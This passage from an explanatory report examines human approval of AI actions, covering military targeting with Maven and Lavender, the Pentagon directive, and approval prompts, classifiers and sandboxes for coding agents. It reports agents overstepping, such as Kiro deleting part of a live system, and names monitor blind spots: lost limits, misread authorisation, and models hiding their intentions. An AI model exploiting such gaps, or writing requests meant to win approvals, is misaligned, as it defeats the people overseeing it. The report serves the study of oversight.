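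The effect of feedback on missed errors may last longer. Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had done, and they then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. By then they also had more practice, and one participant said the results made him suspect a trap in the questions. Planted errors might therefore work better if reviewers find out which ones they missed.

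Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with a machine more readily when they see its answer first. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all answered first and still often changed their answers to match the advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the study cannot show whether the order helped. Dissanayake and colleagues cite other experiments in which designs that made people think harder about a problem reduced over-reliance. Deciding first is difficult to apply to agents, because a reviewer who worked out the right action independently would be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

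Forced delays have a similar weakness, since a person can wait without thinking. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but fixing an error takes time, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers catch more. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw the consequence spelled out approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the plain log, and took less time. Useful information may help more than a compulsory pause.

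Better displays can also make people more confident in an agent's wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work and used the results to build a new display. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the misplaced confidence is a warning. In medicine, too, explanations of an AI's advice do not reliably reduce automation bias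 and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. They base this recommendation on earlier research and did not test it on people who supervise agents. Rotation might also spread skill more widely, or it might leave every reviewer with too little time to learn what normal work looks like.

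### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

Reviewers in these experiments saw errors far more often than most do at work. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, and the coding agent started with faulty code in two tasks out of three. People who expect errors that often have good reason to look for them, so the experiments may overstate how well reviewers do when only one request in a thousand is harmful. On the other hand, volunteers have less at stake, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. One programmer said that he would have checked more if the tasks had seemed important.

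A trial in ordinary clinics gives some reason for optimism. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart. This suggests that the doctors did not just copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

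Bainbridge's irony is the hardest of these ideas to test because people don't lose professional skills during an hour-long experiment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers may lose the knowledge they need over time, and that review can be overwhelmed long before a failure reveals it. To measure the loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for years and regularly test them on planted errors, with and without the machine. They would also have to record which reviewers left and who replaced them, since a new reviewer may never have done the job by hand.

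Experiments also hold constant the rule, the number of requests and the time allowed for each, whereas a manager under pressure can double the workload, cut the staff or drop the review. Experiments can estimate how much protection a review gives under set conditions, but not how long an organisation will maintain those conditions.

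## Human approval in military AI

In the experiments, people approved many harmful requests when they had incomplete information. AI can now propose military targets faster than people can examine them, so reviewers may lack both the facts and the time to check them. American and Israeli officials say people still decide what to attack. A US official has cited Directive 3000.09 to support this claim, but the policy requires less than he suggested.

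### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Both versions require designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, compared the two texts line by line and noted that this wording had not changed. American diplomats had made the phrase central to their position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

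The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It classifies weapons by what they do after someone activates them.

| Category | What the weapon does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected | In the loop |
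| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself | Decides only whether to activate it |

A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not. A missile that searches for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, even though an officer chose to launch it. A rule that permits such a missile can't also require a person to approve every target.

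The Pentagon has never clearly defined the "appropriate" level of human judgement that its directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 version. The vagueness has some justification, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile while planners may have weeks to study a bunker, and no single level of judgement suits both. But officers can come to accept less and less judgement as appropriate without anyone rewriting the directive.

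The directive does require human approval, but for types of weapon rather than individual strikes. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different three must approve it again before troops use it. They check, among other things, that realistic tests have taken place and that operators can switch the weapon off. If later software changes take the weapon outside the earlier approval, the review starts again. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons.

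The deputy defence secretary may also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver, which keeps field commanders from declaring the emergency themselves, as Colonel Klein did at Kunduz. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* also requires notice of waivers.

Software that recommends targets to people is largely exempt from this review. The directive covers only weapons, and even software that counts as part of a weapon is exempt if an operator selects the targets, because the weapon is then semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead.

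The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, though American forces may keep one there in practice. A Pentagon official told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 version, said when it came out that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

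On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach. Horowitz worried less, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

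### The race to deploy

The order to revise the directive came five months into a campaign to adopt AI faster. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy in which Pete Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" force. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

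Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" included testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring.

His reasons were that private companies were improving their models so quickly that troops with last year's version would be at a disadvantage, and that many approval procedures were written for technologies that changed more slowly. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the department would now treat obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks". Soldiers can also die if slow approval leaves them without a tool that would have protected them. Even the critics Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an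 Old System*, think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal.

Hegseth's reasoning resembles the race model described earlier, in which teams know that they are giving up safety. Unlike the managers who approved Challenger's launch, he acknowledged and accepted the extra risk, but he did not estimate either risk. He ordered managers to measure the systems' deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but did not specifically ask for error rates. Without error rates, the department would struggle to tell which checks it could safely drop, so cutting tests for speed would count as erosion.

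The president's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is more balanced in tone. It calls for faster adoption, but also for testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This is on-the-loop oversight, which involves no prior approval. The order mentions human oversight by name only once, in a complaint that rivals use autonomous systems with little regard for it. Trump gives this as one reason to move faster, which is a clear example of competitive pressure. Kane and Chaudhry object that he assigned no office or money to making the systems reliable.

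It is unclear whether the new board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The review comes from a directive and not a statute, so the board's authority seems to cover it. Yet the directive reserves such waivers for the deputy secretary. The under secretary responsible for research also has conflicting roles, because that official sets up the board to remove barriers and sits on the review, which is a barrier itself.

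The Pentagon's capacity to check its AI has not kept up. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The same audit found the AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of the plan for responsible AI unfinished, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small website. The Pentagon also asked Congress to cut the budget of its independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

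### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth issued his strategy. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's targeting platform, Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude running within it. Together they generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven which reports that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

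American forces also hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Both figures are rounded, and planners had probably chosen some of the targets long before the war, so the figures don't establish that people approved everything the software proposed. To judge the human review, one would need to know how many proposed targets people rejected, and why.

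Officials have described the review only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The Pentagon told NOTUS that a human was always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Other commanders said that AI should support the steps leading to an attack but not control them, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. If these statements are accurate, the requirement for human approval stayed in force throughout the campaign. None of them includes details of how long a reviewer spent on a target or what information the reviewer saw.

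In March the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme. According to Bloomberg (2026), a memo dated 9 March said this would allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Those changes would improve oversight, but Maven was already in wide use against Iran by then.

### Minutes per target

Maven is appealing because it needs few people. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, an American army corps used it in a demonstration several years ago to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. As an illustration, suppose that 20 reviewers are on duty at all times and each target needs one reviewer. They have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day to divide among the targets. The right-hand column gives the result if the whole staff is 20 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

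| Targets a day | 20 reviewers always on duty | 20 reviewers working eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 340 (the campaign's average) | 85 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | Under 6 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 60, not counting cover for breaks and days off. If two people had to examine each target, each would have half as much time per target.

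When reviewers have less time for each target, the number of wrong targets they approve can grow faster than the total number of targets. Suppose that one proposed target in 200 is wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones when they have 29 minutes for each target but 50% when they have 6. At 1,000 targets a day and 29 minutes each, they would approve one wrong target. At 5,000 a day and 6 minutes each, they would approve 12 or 13. These rates are invented, but any loss of accuracy under time pressure would have the same effect.

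Average review times can also make a review look hastier than it is. Many targets at the start of a war are airfields, radars and missile sites that analysts have studied for years. A reviewer could approve those quickly and keep most of the time for the doubtful ones, but only if someone can tell which ones are doubtful. A long review is not enough by itself either. Klein and his staff spent about an hour and a half on the tankers at Kunduz and still misjudged who was there.

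Polished recommendations may make doubtful targets harder to spot. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models' fluent suggestions and precise coordinates could invite automation bias. They also see the opposite danger, that operators may stop trusting a model and work around it if the Pentagon rushes it into use without learning how it fails.

### The school at Minab

American forces struck the girls' school at Minab on the first day of the war, when Maven and Claude were helping to produce targets. According to NOTUS, they hit it by mistake because someone had labelled it a military facility, reportedly using outdated data. The strike drew scrutiny to the military's use of AI, but NOTUS does not report that AI chose the school.

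The software may have proposed the school as a target from an old record. Or analysts may have put the building on a target list years earlier, and the software might only have ranked it or played no part. Which of these happened matters for deciding who was responsible, but it matters less for judging the human review, since outdated data could cause a mistake by a person as easily as by software.

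A reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found that they agreed. Klein's staff had a similar problem when they kept questioning a single informant. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs a source that does not depend on the original record, such as recent images of the building or someone who knows the town. The Pentagon had cut most of the civilian-protection staff who might have supplied such knowledge. Software could also help by comparing old labels with new images and flagging buildings whose use seems to have changed. More time would have helped only a reviewer who had such a source.

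### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israeli intelligence officers have given a much more detailed account of human review in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six of them in the Israeli magazine +972. They described an AI system called Lavender, which rated how likely a person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

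By their account, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved general use of the system's lists, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

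The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that army rules required analysts to verify each target independently.

The army may have required independent verification while busy officers confirmed little more than a target's sex, which would explain part of the disagreement. But the army also denied that the system identified militants at all, and that denial directly contradicts the officers' account. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to examine the system.

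If the officers are right, the army measured the system's reliability before it relaxed a check, which most forces in this history did not do. That measurement alone did not justify relaxing the check. At an error rate of 10%, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of 37,000 people, and the army had also raised the number of civilians that officers could endanger in each strike. Like the programmers' reruns of a supplied example, the quick check could not reveal the main error. It could catch a woman on the list, but not a man whom the system had mistaken for a fighter.

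In the officers' account, the human-approval requirement remained in force but protected few of the people who needed it. The comparison with Iran is limited because Lavender rated individual people, whereas many of the first targets in Iran were probably buildings and equipment.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

The 2026 strategy also changed who could limit the military's use of AI. Hegseth wanted models without company policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contract contained safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. When the company refused to remove them, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it in February and March.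 The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons in the future, and he offered to help make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department wanted neither autonomous weapons without human involvement nor mass surveillance of Americans, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

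The two sides were therefore arguing less about current practice than about who should have the power to change it. The government has a strong point about authority, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that a tool won't stop working during an operation. Trump's June memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable such a system, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

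A contract that allows "any lawful use" sets no limit beyond the law, and armies usually restrict themselves more than the law does. The Pentagon can revise its own directive whenever it likes, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contractual promise to keep a person involved. This gives a contract some of the value of an outside regulator, at least while the military has no other supplier. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry, so Anthropic's refusal now has less effect.

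Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

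Neither judgment settles how much human approval a strike needs. Anthropic's safeguard also covered only fully autonomous weapons. It would not have given the people who reviewed Maven's targets in Iran more time, because their approval meant the weapons were not fully autonomous.

### The 2027 defence bill

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Critics at the hearing warned that targeting could move faster than people can verify it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved rules on military AI in June as part of the 2027 defence bill. The rules draw mainly on a Democratic bill, but the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize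 uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

Its text would affect the directive, the authority to waive it and daily practice differently.

| What can change | Position in late 2026 | What the committee's text would do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The president has ordered a revision; the public wording on human judgement dates from 2012 | Put that wording and the weapons review into law |
| Approval authority | A board can waive requirements that do not come from a statute | Place the review beyond that board's power, because it would become statutory |
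| Practice | A few people can process far more targets than before | Require monitoring, ways to stop a system, records of how it selected targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses |

The near-miss records could be especially useful, because engineers and officers could learn from a wrong target that a reviewer rejected, or from one that the reviewer missed and that happened to be an empty building. General Allen's order to investigate breaches that hurt nobody served a similar purpose in Afghanistan. However, the committee would rely on the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

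The committee specified what a system must allow people to do, but not how much judgement they must exercise. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain what those levels are. A minimum time for each target would be a crude solution, because there is no time to spare when a missile is incoming, and reviewers can use the time poorly. Congress could instead require the military to report how many targets each reviewer handled and how many they rejected.

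The bill is firmer on nuclear weapons. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to prohibit both. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, doubts that Congress can write lasting rules for AI, because the technology may make them obsolete in six months. Horowitz thinks Congress could usefully put the central role of human decisions about force into law. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong safeguards.

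The Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Its planners aim to have the command operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They are asking Congress for new powers, including over purchasing, but the memo does not address who would approve individual strikes. They wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

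## How people approve the actions of AI agents

Unlike military reviewers, who work under rules that someone else sets, people who use AI agents can usually change the rules themselves, sometimes from the approval prompt itself. The law seldom stops them, since most agents are not necessarily "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). How much people check therefore depends mostly on software design and habit.

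### How an agent asks for permission

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six settings for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent may read files in the project folder and run commands that change nothing, but it asks before most edits, shell commands and network connections. When it asks to run a shell command, the user may also be able to approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead. When the agent submits a plan, the first option normally both approves the plan and turns on auto mode.

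| Setting | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also change, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Research, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Edit project files, and do whatever else the classifier allows |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
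| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no prompt and no classifier |

Anthropic has extended auto mode from individual and team plans to every plan, so most interactive sessions in recent versions start in it. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law.

The program enforces these settings, and Anthropic warns that instructions to the model do not change what the program allows. In auto mode, the classifier follows a request such as "wait until I review before deploying". But it rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A user who wants a guarantee has to write a rule that blocks the command.

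By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit chosen files and run local commands, and asks for approval before doing anything outside it. Bengio and colleagues describe three levels of restriction in OpenAI's Operator, which carried out tasks on websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

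### What users do as they gain experience

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

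The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably differed from the others from the start, and the comparison can't show how much any one person changed.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, according to Anthropic. About half of command-line users had written rules to skip some prompts, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost any action. For example, a rule that pre-approves every Python program lets an agent do anything a Python program can do. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

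*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that restarts Codex with its checks off. OpenAI's staff presumably understand the risk better than most people, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main cause.

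People who still see prompts refuse very few of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the August announcement reported 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half within months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the most critical users may have moved to other settings.

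Outside the AI companies, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined Claude Code sessions at firms that use Jellyfish's software to track their engineers' work. The person was active for less than about a third of the time in 9% of ordinary turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a person who types for two minutes is active for most of a three-minute turn but almost none of a two-hour one. In some of the longest turns, the agent was also just waiting for automated tests to finish.

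### Erosion or sensible reallocation?

Mitchell and colleagues interpret such habits as an erosion of oversight. Users have to get work done with the agent and supervise it at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users begin to judge by shortcuts, such as whether the plan sounds fluent or the code passes its tests. They then lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes the next request harder to judge. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so any such effect has time to build up.

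Mitchell and colleagues also describe how agents could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user satisfaction, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour agents that write requests that way. They present this loop as a possibility, without measurements showing that it has happened, and argue mainly from research on other kinds of automation.

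Anthropic reads its own figures more favourably. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people have moved their oversight to where it matters rather than given it up. Bengio and colleagues take a similar position. Under their principle of graduated autonomy, developers should use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval, and match human checks to an action's risk and reversibility. They also conclude that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing, but they cite Anthropic's study for this, so their conclusion isn't separate evidence.

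Long tasks make the reallocation argument much stronger. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions a 25-hour Codex run and Claude Code projects that lasted several days. Nobody can approve every step of such a run, and a rule requiring it would lead people to abandon the task or switch the rule off.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and a turn without approval prompts can contain many more actions. If, hypothetically, a new user's turn had 10 actions and an experienced user's had 30, a new user who interrupted 5% of turns would step in once every 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupted 9% would step in once every 333.

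People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't separate them from ordinary help.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that human oversight has eroded. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, even though it cannot get tired or bored.

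The stronger evidence differs by kind of review. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant over a session, which looks like erosion, but users readily reject plans, which suggests that they may have moved their attention from single commands to plans. That would be sensible if plans revealed the dangers, but an agent can follow an approved plan and still delete the wrong folder.

### Data that would tell them apart

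Better measurements could settle much of this. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and tracking how long people spend on each request. The table lists other tests that would distinguish between the two readings.

| Measurement | If oversight is eroding | If users are reallocating it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful actions | Experienced users stop fewer, whether by refusing or interrupting | They stop as many or more |
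| Time spent on each request | Falls for routine and risky requests alike | Falls only for routine ones |
| Timing of interruptions | Unrelated to danger | Often just before a harmful action |
| Switch to a less reliable agent | Users leave auto-approval on | Users go back to approving |
| Doing the task without the agent | Skill declines | Skill holds steady |

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a partial version of the first test. A better version would follow the same people for a year as they worked on their own projects, and count an interruption as a success if it came before the damage.

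The fourth test may be the most revealing. Someone who relaxed approval because the agent was reliable should tighten it when the agent gets worse. AI companies release new models every few months, so they could check their logs for this without planting anything.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the prompt open without reading it, then approve the action.

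### What replaces the prompt

Claude Code's classifier is a second language model. In the design Anthropic described, it reads the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a command. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged.

The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but in 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews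 every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

That trade-off can lead to drift because a company under pressure to interrupt its users less can adjust the classifier. People knew when they had stopped reading prompts, but after a change to the classifier they will notice only that their work goes more smoothly.

For many users, though, auto mode restored some checking, because it sets aside the very broad rules they had written and has the classifier review commands that used to run unchecked. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because prompts were driving engineers to switch off checks entirely, and the classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users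 had chosen their own settings, and if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower the auto-mode figure.

Codex combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer, which checks actions that would go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the reviewer reduced the number of prompts a person would see from 720 to three. It caught about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, but it does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and OpenAI warns that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

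The independent developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that he fully accepted that automated review was better than constant prompts, but wanted more outside confirmation of Anthropic's results. He described a software package whose instructions tell users to download files with a tool that secretly steals their data. The command looks routine, and he doubted that any classifier could stop it. He preferred to run agents in a sandbox where they cannot reach anything valuable. Such a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to set it up again for each new task, and the restricted access limits how much useful work the agent can do.

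A third replacement is to ask only about serious actions. A Singaporean government framework cited by Bengio and colleagues lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of about a million actions by its business customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would make roughly eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to think about each one properly. The weak point is deciding which actions are serious, because a harmful action can look routine, like the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

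In all of these arrangements, the user approves a task and a set of limits in advance rather than each action. Similarly, the American directive on autonomous weapons has officials approve a type of weapon rather than each shot. This is still on-the-loop oversight if the user watches and can stop the agent, but not when the agent works overnight, as at the robotics company Nuro, where engineers find finished code changes in the morning.

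A person's approval may still be required at a later step. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from merging a code change into the main project if no person has approved it, and from approving its own changes. This moves the requirement from individual commands to the finished work, so a person can judge the result as a whole but has much more to review. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average. At 1,000 lines an hour, a hurried pace, one such change would take nearly 12 hours to read.

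The evidence for relaxing approval prompts comes almost entirely from programming. Anthropic noted in February that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before release. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps as well, but said its published test results were for Claude Code only. It says it used those findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. But graduated autonomy, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, would require a track record in the new setting too. An agent that answers a customer's email can do harm that no test suite would catch.

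### Outages at Amazon

The best-documented case of an incident leading a company to add checks is at Amazon, which disputes much of the account. In December 2025, its coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt part of a live system and took a tool for tracking cloud spending offline, according to Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The company blamed an engineer's access rights, which were broader than expected. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

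Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It presented this as a lesson from a small incident that any tool could have caused. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one lasting six hours. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (The Decoder) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites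 internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon sells Kiro and has urged its engineers to use AI, so it has reasons to play down AI's part. The reporters relied on internal documents, which may have described plans that later changed. The December rule is firmer evidence because Amazon announced it. It fits the pattern in which an accident brings back checking, though this check may have been new. Amazon required a second person to approve access to live systems, where a mistake would do the most damage, rather than making Kiro ask for approval more often.

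Anthropic could bring approval prompts back much faster by turning auto mode off from its own servers. New sessions that would have used auto mode would then start in Manual mode. Users who had grown used to working without prompts could still switch them off again.

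## Company commitments and laws when rivals advance

AI companies also set approval requirements for their own decisions, such as whether to release a new model or keep training it. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework, a voluntary policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company goes ahead. The companies date each revision, so outsiders can see when a requirement changed and what reason the company gave.

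### The first promises and their revisions

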